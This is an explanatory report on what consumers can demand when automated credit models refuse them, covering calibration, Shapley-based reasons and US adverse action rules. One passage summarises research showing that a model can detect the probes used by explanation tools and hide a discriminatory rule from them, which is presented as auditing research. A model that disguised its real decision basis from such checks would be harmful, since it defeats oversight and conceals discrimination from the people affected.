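# Explaining AI decisions to consumers: what a person should be able to demand

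## What there is to explain: the reasons, the score and its track record

Companies and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a job interview or hours of home care. Such a model turns facts about a person into a number, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do something the organisation cares about, such as falling behind on repayments. The organisation then acts on the number, sometimes through an employee and sometimes automatically. Some of these models are points tables that fit on a sheet of paper, and others combine hundreds of decision trees. People commonly call all of them artificial intelligence (AI), but *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that it is still unclear whether the simplest ones count as AI under the European Union's AI Act.

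People who are turned down by an automated system usually want to know why. US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. But people disagree about what a good explanation should contain. It could list the reasons in ordinary words, give the model's score and the arithmetic behind it, or provide evidence of how well such scores have predicted what people went on to do. Each of these lets a person do different things, as the example of a loan application shows.

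### One application, step by step

Nora, an invented applicant, applies for credit. The lender starts with the data she wrote on the form and the file a credit bureau keeps on her past borrowing. It then computes features from this data. A feature is one piece of information about a person that a model uses, such as the length of their credit history or the share of their card limit they have used.

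This first step already involves choices. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) use a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers with ten features, including age, monthly income, debt ratio and past late payments. Before fitting a model, they fill each gap with the median value for that feature, trim extreme values, and turn age and several of the counts into yes-or-no features. These steps are ordinary practice, but they mean that a model may use an income the borrower never had.

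Next the lender needs an outcome to predict. In that dataset it is a payment at least 90 days overdue within two years, and "default" will do as a name for it. Developers then fit a model to past borrowers whose outcomes they know. A common choice in credit scoring is a logistic model. It begins with a constant, the intercept, and each feature that applies to the person adds or subtracts a fixed amount, its weight. A standard formula turns the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

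p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is the number a model produces about a person. It can be a predicted probability or points that stand for one. In a sample scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven present, a borrower who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, a borrower who has done so once loses 13, and one who has done so twice or more loses 29. A high monthly income adds at most 5. More points mean less risk. Designers commonly fix how many points correspond to a doubling of the odds, so anyone who has the conversion rule can turn the points back into a probability.

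Some models need a correction before their output can be read as a probability. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system that adds up many small decision trees, gives extra weight to the rarer outcome in training, which tends to distort the raw output. The system therefore adjusts that output to bring it into line with observed default rates, then classes any applicant scoring 0.23 or higher as a predicted default.

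That threshold is the cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. The lender chooses it separately from the model, based on what mistakes cost. The measure that Chi and Birbil use counts turning away one good borrower as p/(1−p) of the benefit of avoiding one defaulter, where p is the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10% the fraction is one ninth, so the lender behaves as if one default cost as much as nine good loans earn. At 23%, the lender behaves as if it cost as much as a little over three earn. None of this depends on the applicant, but changing the cut-off can turn a refusal into an approval.

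### Two lenders with the same reasons

Nora has had credit for only a year and has nearly reached the limit on her card. She applies to two lenders, both of which refuse anyone whose predicted probability of default reaches 10%. Both use a logistic model with the same intercept and the same two features, but different weights.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Short credit history | +0.6 | +0.3 |
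| High card use | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Total (z) | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Predicted probability of default | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Decision at a cut-off of 10% | Refuse | Approve |

One lender has just refused Nora and the other has approved her. If she asks what counted against her, both can truthfully say that a short credit history and high card use raise the risk of default, but those reasons can't explain why their decisions differed.

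The literature has no settled pair of terms for the explanation she got and the one she is missing, so this report defines two. A conceptual explanation describes in ordinary concepts which factors count and in which direction, without the numbers. An empirical explanation describes how a person's data produced their score (the predicted probability) and how often people with that score went on to have the predicted outcome.

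Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford, instead distinguishes three kinds of interpretability in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI. One is the engineers' kind, which concerns how a model works and includes much of what the first half of an empirical explanation does. Another is the trust-inducing kind, which is whatever people need in order to rely on a model with confidence. Shah gives a hospital example that comes close to the second half of an empirical explanation, in which a doctor who must decide whether to call a dying patient's family needs to know only that the algorithm was right "the last nine out of ten times".

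Shah's causal explanations are the closest kind to conceptual ones, but a conceptual explanation can cite a factor that isn't a cause. High cholesterol helps cause heart attacks, so citing it to explain a risk score gives a cause as well as a reason. A short credit history probably doesn't cause anyone to default, but it correlates with default in past data, and a lender can cite it as a factor without claiming more than that. Shah thinks the law should require causal explanations when automated systems deny people loans, job interviews or housing, to ensure that the decisions are fair. That would be hard to do for many credit features, because the model relies on correlation.

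### Where the number came from

The first half of Nora's empirical explanation is a short sum. Someone without her short history or her card use would have a total of −3.0 and a predicted probability of 4.7%. At Lender A, her short history adds 0.6 and her card use adds 0.4, which brings her total to −2.0 and her predicted probability to 11.9%. With the weights and the cut-off, she could redo the sum by hand.

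She could also see that Lender A would approve her if either feature were absent, since her probability would be 8.3% without the high card use and 6.9% without the short history. Lender B approves her even with both. "High card use raises risk" is true of both models, so she needs the arithmetic to tell whether it led to a refusal.

A larger model's score is harder to split into contributions from individual features, because the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others. For such models, developers often use Shapley attribution, which divides a score difference among features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

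### How such numbers have fared

A perfectly transparent sum can still produce a bad prediction. Whether 11.9% deserves belief depends on what happened to earlier borrowers with that score, and the usual test is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the standard definition. Applied to loans, it requires for every score s that the model produces:

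P(default | score = s) = s

About 12% of the people to whom the model gives a 12% chance of default should actually default. Real models meet this condition only roughly. Analysts check it by grouping people with similar scores and counting how many defaulted.

Such a count could test the two lenders' conflicting estimates. Both models use the same two features, so both group Nora with people who have a short history and high card use. If the lenders draw their customers from the same population, that group has a single default rate, and at least one of the estimates is wrong. Among 1,000 such borrowers, a rate of 11.9% means about 119 defaults and a rate of 8.3% about 83, and chance alone would rarely account for a difference that large. Among 100 borrowers, the expected counts are about 12 and 8, and chance could easily produce either one whichever rate was correct. A lender that works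 with small probabilities therefore needs a far longer record than the nine correct predictions out of ten that may be enough for Shah's doctor.

Lender A refuses everyone at 11.9%, so it never learns how those people would have repaid. Lender B will learn this because it lends to them. Lender A has to rely on evidence from older loans or other lenders, or assume that the formula also holds for the people it refuses.

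Calibration alone also doesn't show that a model is good. Suppose that 7% of all applicants default, and a model gives every applicant a score of 7%. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between applicants, and a lender with a cut-off of 10% would approve them all. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains exactly every second day. This forecaster is calibrated, and so is a rival who always announces 0% or 100% and is always right. A useful score therefore has to match frequencies and also separate people, which Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls sharpness.

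A frequency also describes a group, and this limit matters more to the person concerned. Höltgen describes calibration as giving the number of events that will occur "without telling you which ones". If the figure of 11.9% is right, about 88 of every 100 people whom Lender A refuses at that score would have repaid. Nora may well be one of them, but that would not show that the lender made a mistake, because its policy allows for refusing some people who would have repaid. She therefore needs a better ground for complaint than her own confidence that she would have repaid.

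A person belongs to many groups, and it is unclear which one should be used to interpret her score. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) gives the example of Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The scores are calibrated within racial groups and within age groups, but not within the sexes. Among white people with a score of 8, and likewise among 20-year-olds, 80% have the outcome. The figure is 67.5% among women with that score and 70% among white 20-year-old women. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Hu argues that finer checks cannot remove it, because for any model that makes mistakes, one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong, and the scores will not be calibrated within that group.

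Dawid reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. A risk is relative to the information used to calculate it. If Lender A also looked at job tenure, its 11.9% group might split into people at 5% and people at 25%, and both the coarser and the finer scores could be calibrated. Two sound forecasts can therefore disagree about one case. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain on a day when another gives 30%, because they group the days differently. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes the reference class problem as closely related to model multiplicity, in which several models predict about equally well overall but score the same person differently.

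A track record can still be useful to Nora, but she can learn very little from a bare statement such as "our scores are accurate". She would need to know whose outcomes the lender counted, over what period, and whether anyone checked people in her situation separately. A prediction of 12% can be right on average but wrong for recent immigrants, for example, whose credit histories are short for reasons unrelated to how they handle money. Track records can also go out of date. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, reported in 2026 that the share of mortgage borrowers who later fell 90 days or more behind had risen by 0.1 percentage points in each of the two score bands below 620 and stayed flat in higher ones. The increase is small, but it shows that the risk associated with a given score can change.

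### What an explanation is for

Asking people which of these kinds of explanation they like does little to help choose between them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how just people found algorithmic decisions under different styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly when participants saw several styles side by side, and the researchers concluded that there may be no best approach. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), laypeople rated six styles in scenarios that included a refused loan, and no style came out best for everyone. Liking an explanation is also a poor guide to its value, because a letter may reassure an applicant without making them any better able to act.

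A better test is what the explanation lets a person do. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that explanations should help people understand why a decision came out as it did, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future. The test for every case that follows uses a slightly narrower version of these aims: understanding the decision, finding an error in it, and changing the outcome next time.

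The conceptual explanation gives Nora only a partial understanding of the decision. She learns that her history and her card use counted and, if the list of reasons is complete, that other things such as her postcode did not. She would also need the score and the cut-off to see how far she fell short, and the weights to see why another lender with the same concerns said yes.

Different information exposes different kinds of error. The simplest kind is a wrong entry. Suppose the bureau still lists a card balance that Nora paid off months ago. The reason "high card use" would probably prompt her to check, and at Lender A the correction would bring her down to 8.3% and get her the loan. A vaguer reason such as "credit file" might not. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its records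 overstate her debts relative to her income. They argue that the surest remedy is for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. She would need access to the data for this, but not reasons or a score.

A second kind of error occurs when a generally sound pattern does not hold for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the reasoning behind the pattern fails in his case. A conceptual explanation gives him something to object to, which a bare probability would not, but he still needs a good deal of medical knowledge to see the objection. Huang and Grote set a modest standard for success. The information should show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger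 a review, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong.

The model itself may also be unreliable, and individuals cannot easily discover this because they cannot judge its calibration from one refusal. Huang and Grote leave the model's overall reliability to experts, who test it and then assure the public that it meets a proper standard. That is reasonable as long as the experts do the testing and someone publishes the results. Seeing the model's calculations does not guarantee that people will notice a fault, either. In a Microsoft Research experiment that Stanford HAI describes, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. When an apartment was unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, participants who could see the model's calculations were more likely to go along with its prediction than those who could not.

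The missing numbers matter most when Nora wants to change the outcome next time. From the conceptual explanation, she knows to use less of her card limit, but not whether that will be enough. At Lender A it would be, provided that the lender has not changed its model or its cut-off by the time she reapplies. If the cut-off were 8% instead of 10%, the same change would leave her at 8.3%, and the lender would refuse her again. She would have received the same list of reasons under either cut-off. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to differ, could have shown her that she needed to do more, without disclosing any of the model's weights.

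## The letter a US lender must send when it refuses credit

A US lender that refuses Nora credit must give her reasons, but it does not have to tell her how much she would need to change. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending that Congress extended in 1976, and from Regulation B, the rules that put the Act into practice. Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice. Closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit can also be an adverse action.

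### What the letter must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is in charge of Regulation B. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which governs these letters, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, the letter must either state the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score.

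The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the letter to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The letter may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, if the lender refused an applicant because of the age of her car, the letter must say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a debt. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

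The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". It can therefore satisfy the rule without giving a conceptual explanation, which includes the direction in which each factor counts. Nora can guess that her credit history is too short, but someone whose letter names the age of her car may not know whether the lender would have preferred an older or a newer one.

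Many lenders combine a score with an employee's judgement, and the reasons in the letter must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a middle range that an employee must review, and the employee refuses the application, the letter must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the letter must name that fact. A separate law entitles many refused applicants to see a credit score and the main factors behind it, but listing those factors does not meet the lender's duty to give reasons for the refusal.

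The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces the purposes of the letter to court rulings and a 1976 Senate report. One purpose is to prevent discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain a refusal have more reason not to discriminate. Another is to educate applicants, who can then work on their credit or, if the lender relied on wrong or incomplete information, get it corrected. Congress also hoped the letters would improve competition among lenders.

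Educating applicants requires more from a letter than deterring discrimination does. Having to name the true factors may deter a lender from discriminating even if applicants throw their letters away. The specific reasons that Regulation B requires can point applicants to an error in their file, but they do not show how much has to change for the lender to approve them.

### The guidance on complex models and its withdrawal

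The CFPB's 2022 circular dealt with lenders whose models are too complex for them to work out why a particular applicant failed. It said the duty to give reasons applies whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding the model is no defence. A footnote warned about post-hoc explanation methods, which analyse a finished model from the outside to estimate what drove its output. These methods approximate the model, and lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible for some models.

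A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague and inaccurate wording. The CFPB publishes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and the circular warned lenders not to tick the closest item if it was not the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes her profession affects her future income. An applicant given that reason might send better proof of her earnings, which would not help.

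The circular's other main example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the letter might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

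The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, counts 67 in its summary of the notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The full notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives mainly policy reasons. The agency is cutting back enforcement and now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the agency is still reviewing the documents.

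The notice says that many of the documents adopted readings inconsistent with the law, and it criticises one by name for its position on fees for account information. The Center's summary therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the notice does not question the content of any of them. But the notice does not identify any error in the two circulars on refusal letters.

The withdrawal probably changed the law very little. The circulars were statements of policy that never bound lenders, and they mostly applied rules that remain in force. The rule against ticking the closest item, for instance, comes from the commentary to Regulation B. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's worked examples about professions and shops to follow, and an applicant who gets a vague letter can no longer cite them as the agency's current view.

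The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, also left the duty to give reasons intact, but one of its changes affects what an applicant can do with her letter. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes this test and states that the Act does not recognise such claims.

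Suppose a letter gives an applicant's profession as the reason for refusing her credit. Under the old regulation, she could have argued that using this factor unjustifiably disadvantaged women, whatever the lender intended. Under the CFPB's new reading, she would have to show that the lender intentionally used profession as a proxy for sex. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

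Lenders may use age as a predictive factor only in scoring systems that meet certain statistical standards, and they must keep checking that such a system still predicts risk. A comment in the 2026 rule gives examples of these checks, and the first is to calculate the delinquency rate for each band of scores. This is close to the calibration test Nora would need to judge her 11.9%. Some lenders may therefore already have a track record, the second half of an empirical explanation, in their files, but the rules on refusal letters do not require them to share it.

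### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

A lender with a points table still has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which both compare an applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The first uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any method that gives results substantially similar to those of either one.

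The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose Nora applies to a third lender, Lender C, whose scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 75. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Nora's points | Average of those who just pass | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 5 | 17 | 12 | 24 | 19 |
| Card use | 8 | 22 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 14 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
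| Late payments | 30 | 25 | −5 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 78 | 25 | 110 | 57 |

A letter that gives two reasons would list card use and length of credit history under the first method, and recent applications and length of credit history under the second. Both lists are true, and a lender may use either method.

But the first list is more useful to Nora. If she matched people who just pass in the two factors it names, she would have 79 points and get the loan. If she matched them in the two factors on the second list, she would have 69 and the lender would refuse her again. The second method puts recent applications first because most applicants have made far fewer than Nora, but people who just pass have made nearly as many as she has.

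### Choosing the reasons in a complex model

In a complex model, high card use may count more when the credit history is short, and the lender has to decide how much of the combined effect to attribute to each factor.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo propose dividing it with a form of Shapley attribution called baseline Shapley. The bank later applied for a patent on the method. It compares the refused applicant with one reference applicant whom the model would approve, usually in log-odds, which in Nora's case are the total z.

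Suppose Lender A's model adds an extra 0.5 when a short history and high card use occur together. Nora's total rises from −2.0 to −1.5, and her predicted probability of default from 11.9% to 18.2%. The reference applicant has neither feature and a total of −3.0, so the method divides the difference of 1.5 between the features. It starts with the reference applicant and switches one feature at a time to Nora's value, recording how much the total rises at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the rises for each feature.

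| Order of switching | Added by short history | Added by high card use |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Card use first | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Whichever feature comes second picks up the extra 0.5, so averaging splits it equally. The shares add up to 1.5, and a one-reason letter would name the short history. For a model with K factors, the share of factor k is:

E_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

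Here f(S) is the log-odds the model gives a hybrid applicant with Nora's values for the factors in the set S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The sum covers every set S that does not contain k. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

With three factors, there are six orders and eight versions of the applicant to score, including Nora and the reference. With 20 factors, there are more than a million versions. But if the model combines factors only in pairs, Nair and colleagues need just four scores for each pair, or 760 for 20 factors.

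Other popular tools fit a simple model to the complex one near a single applicant. Nair and colleagues argue that these tools will not work if the refused and approved applicants are far apart and the simple model fits badly in between. Baseline Shapley runs the lender's actual model at every step, so calculating it in full avoids the kind of approximation that worried the CFPB in 2022. However, the model must score hybrids, some of which could not exist, such as a person with a one-year credit history and a ten-year-old credit card.

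### The reference applicant

The method works with any approved applicant as the reference, so the lender has to choose one. Nair and colleagues say it is common to choose a profile with very favourable values, but that a more typical profile, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable. A third option is the profile closest to the applicant's that the model would approve, which would show her the smallest change that would have got her the loan. The lender could limit the changes to factors she can control.

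They also see drawbacks in using the nearest approved profile as the reference. The boundary between approval and refusal is uncertain because it comes from a model fitted to data. The reference would also differ between applicants, which a lender may find hard to explain to customers.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for comparing a refused applicant with someone close to the approval boundary. A refusal letter is supposed to explain why the lender said no instead of yes, and a comparison with someone who barely qualified does that more directly than a comparison with an ideal borrower. This comparison also serves the letter's educational purpose by showing applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The first of the commentary's two methods uses it too. Nair and colleagues' own illustration,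 however, uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. A demanding standard of comparison can put a factor at the top of the list even though many successful applicants share it, as Lender C's two lists show.

A lender could instead use several approved applicants and average the results. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes this version, in which the lender gives each applicant a weight. The shares still add up exactly to the average difference in score, but they would do so whichever applicants the lender chose, so the exact total doesn't show that the comparison was suitable.

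The same paper identifies a problem with combining related features into one factor before calculating its share, as lenders often do. A large share for card borrowing does not reveal whether the trouble was high use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit. Nora could pay down a high balance, but if her limit is low, she might do better to ask her card company to raise it. Adding up the features' separate shares can also give a different result from calculating the group's share directly.

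### A letter that leaves out the most useful reasons

Even with a good reference, the factors with the largest shares may not be the ones an applicant most needs to know about. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high card use together raise her log-odds of default by 4, but neither does so alone. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 by itself, and inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, add 2.5.

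| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In half of the orders, the short history comes before the high card use and adds nothing, because the combination is not yet complete. In the other half, it comes after and adds the full 4. Each of the two factors therefore averages 2, so a letter that gives two reasons names delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either the short history or the high card use would remove all 4.

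Suppose also that her log-odds are 3.5 above the lender's cut-off, and that her card company has reported the wrong balance. Correcting the balance would get her the loan, but correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. The lender has followed the method exactly and each reason in the letter is true, but nothing in it would lead her to check her card balance.

A letter with four reasons would cover every factor in this example, but if a model used dozens of factors, important ones could fall below the top four. Even with the full list, she would need the numbers or a counterfactual explanation to know that the card balance alone was enough to change the decision.

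Shanklin and colleagues show that a lender can also go wrong by ranking factors by how much the score would improve if the applicant corrected each one alone. Suppose the model adds the penalty of 4 when either factor is present, not only when both are. Correcting one then changes nothing because the other still triggers the penalty, so this ranking gives both factors zero and the letter might mention neither. Baseline Shapley would give each 2. Neither ranking suits every model, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender that orders its reasons by Shapley shares needs to justify doing so.

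### Different tests of accuracy

Regulation B requires the reasons to "accurately describe" the factors scored. Researchers call a similar property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour in the case explained. They measure it in many ways, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of these measures can each favour a different explanation of the same output.

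The first measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It measures the error in using those numbers to predict how the score changes when someone alters the features, so a lower result is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the features that the explanation picks out as most important are kept, so a small fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is better.

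The proof uses an invented model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each pick out a different pair of features:

| Features picked out | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
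| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it picks out produce a score of only 1 on their own.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to different interpretations of what an explanation means. A letter that names Nora's credit history and card use could mean that these two factors were enough to get her application refused, however good the rest of it was, or that she would have got the loan without them. Sufficiency comes closer to testing the first meaning, and comprehensiveness the second. Regulation B does not specify which meaning applies. If the aim is to help applicants qualify next time, the second seems the better standard, because it concerns what would happen if those problems were gone.

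Lenders can also buy software that generates reasons. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford tested tools from seven companies, along with free ones, on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably found features that mattered to a refusal, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. The study is good evidence that complexity alone does not prevent a lender from giving relevant reasons. It also suggests that two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different letters if they bought different software.

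### When the lender's interests oppose the applicant's

Bordt, Finck and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), question the assumption made so far that the lender is trying to give the best reasons it can. A refused applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, while the lender would prefer that she not contest it. For a complex model, the explanation depends on the method, its settings and the data used for comparison, and there is usually no agreed correct answer to check it against. The lender makes all these choices, so it can pick the explanation that is hardest to contest and still write nothing false. Lender C, for example, could send whichever of its two lists the applicant was less likely to contest.

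The argument has less force where rules limit the lender's choices. Regulation B forbids a lender to omit a principal reason, and its commentary ties the selection of reasons to two known methods. Shanklin and colleagues' work partly answers the argument by showing that the purposes of the letter can favour some choices over others, such as a reference point close to the approval boundary. A regulator could also require lenders to fix their method in advance and use it for every applicant, which would stop them from picking a convenient explanation case by case. But at present the lender decides how to group features and how to divide combined effects, and it need not disclose either decision in the letter. An interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read, would leave less room for such choices.

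A dishonest lender could even build a model that misleads the explanation tool. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how to do this with two popular tools. LIME fits a simple model around one person's case, and SHAP estimates Shapley attributions. Both alter a person's data many times and record how the model responds, and the altered records often look unlike those of any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these artificial records. Their system used a protected characteristic, such as race, to make decisions about real people, but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial record. The tools could then report harmless features as the most important. In one test, on German credit data, the hidden rule was based on gender.

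Baseline Shapley could be vulnerable to the same trick, because it also relies on the model's scores for hybrids that may look artificial. The demonstration shows that such deception is possible, but not that any lender does it, and a lender that tried would be breaking the law. An investigator with the lender's records could compare its decisions for otherwise similar men and women without using the explanation tool.

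Nora can't make that comparison with a single letter, so she depends on someone else to do it. In the Federal Register notice withdrawing the circulars, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to areas where a statute requires it. It also said that much of that work overlaps with the responsibilities of other federal agencies and the states, which can still investigate.

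## Access to the score itself under US credit reporting law

Regulation B entitles Nora to reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 often entitles her to a credit score as well. The Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, companies that gather information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. The best known are the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep files on most American adults. A credit score is a number calculated from such a file, often with one of FICO's formulas.

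### What the lender must disclose

A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must tell her so and name the bureau that supplied the report. Since 2011 it has also had to disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores under that model, the date of the score, the company that supplied it and the key factors that lowered it. The lender need list no more than four factors, or five if one of them is how often lenders have recently checked her file. It must disclose the score even if the score played only a small part in the refusal.

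Nora's letter might therefore give a score of 583 on a range from 300 to 850, with high card use and a short credit history as the key factors. These factors explain the score, not the refusal, so they can differ from the principal reasons. If the lender turned her down because her income was too low, for example, the key factors would not include income, because credit files don't record it.

The score in the letter may also not be the one that decided Nora's application. Many lenders use their own model to combine a bureau's score with other information, such as income. The result may fall outside the Act's definition of a credit score, in which case the lender discloses the bureau's score instead. Nora might then mistake one input for the whole basis of the decision.

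### What the number leaves out

A score of 583 is just past the middle of its range, but that doesn't make Nora an average risk. To read it as a probability, she would need the conversion rule. Suppose that on this scale 600 points stand for ten borrowers who repay for every one who defaults, and that every extra 40 points double those odds:

odds of repaying = 10 × 2^((score − 600) / 40)

At 583 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a default risk of about 12%, the same as Lender A calculated. But if 600 points stood for odds of 20 to 1, a score of 583 would mean a risk of about 6%. The lender could send an identical letter in both cases, because the Act does not require it to disclose the conversion rule or the default rate among people with her score.

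The lender does not have to disclose its cut-off either. On the first scale, a cut-off of 10% corresponds to 594 points, so Nora is 11 points short. Reducing her card use would lower her risk at Lender A to 8.3% and raise her score to about 606. If she knew the cut-off, she could watch her score and reapply once it passed 594. Otherwise, she might reapply at 590, or wait a year longer than she needs to. Lenders change their cut-offs, but a letter could give the cut-off with a date, as it already does for the score.

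Some borrowers also learn how their score compares with other consumers' scores, because lenders that charge riskier customers higher rates can meet a separate disclosure rule by giving applicants a notice with that comparison. Nora might learn that she scores higher than 15% of consumers, but the notice would not tell her how many people with her score default, or how high she must rank to get the loan.

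### Seeing the file and disputing it

The Act gives Nora stronger rights over the data behind the score. After a refusal, she has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of her report. She can dispute anything in it that she believes is wrong or incomplete, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong, and delete anything it can't verify. If the file still shows the card balance she paid off months ago, she can dispute it to have it removed. The lender does not have to reopen her application afterwards, so she may need to apply again.

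These rights work well when an entry is wrong, because Nora knows her own debts better than the bureau does. They help much less when the entries are right but the score is miscalculated. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement with consumers whose scores Equifax misreported to lenders during a three-week coding error in 2022. Equifax said the error had not affected the credit reports themselves, so a consumer who checked her report at the time would have found nothing to dispute.

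The disclosed number might have made her suspicious if it was far below a score she had seen shortly before. But scores for the same person often differ even when there is no error, because bureaus hold slightly different data and lenders use different versions of the formula. A consumer can compare only a few of her own scores, whereas Equifax could compare millions from before and after a change to its software.

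### Student-loan borrowers who looked at their scores

A score may affect what people do even if it comes without a default rate or a cut-off. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) tested this in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, a field experiment with more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student-loan company. All of them could view their FICO scores free on the company's website, but the researchers randomly chose some to also get regular emails saying that an updated score was available.

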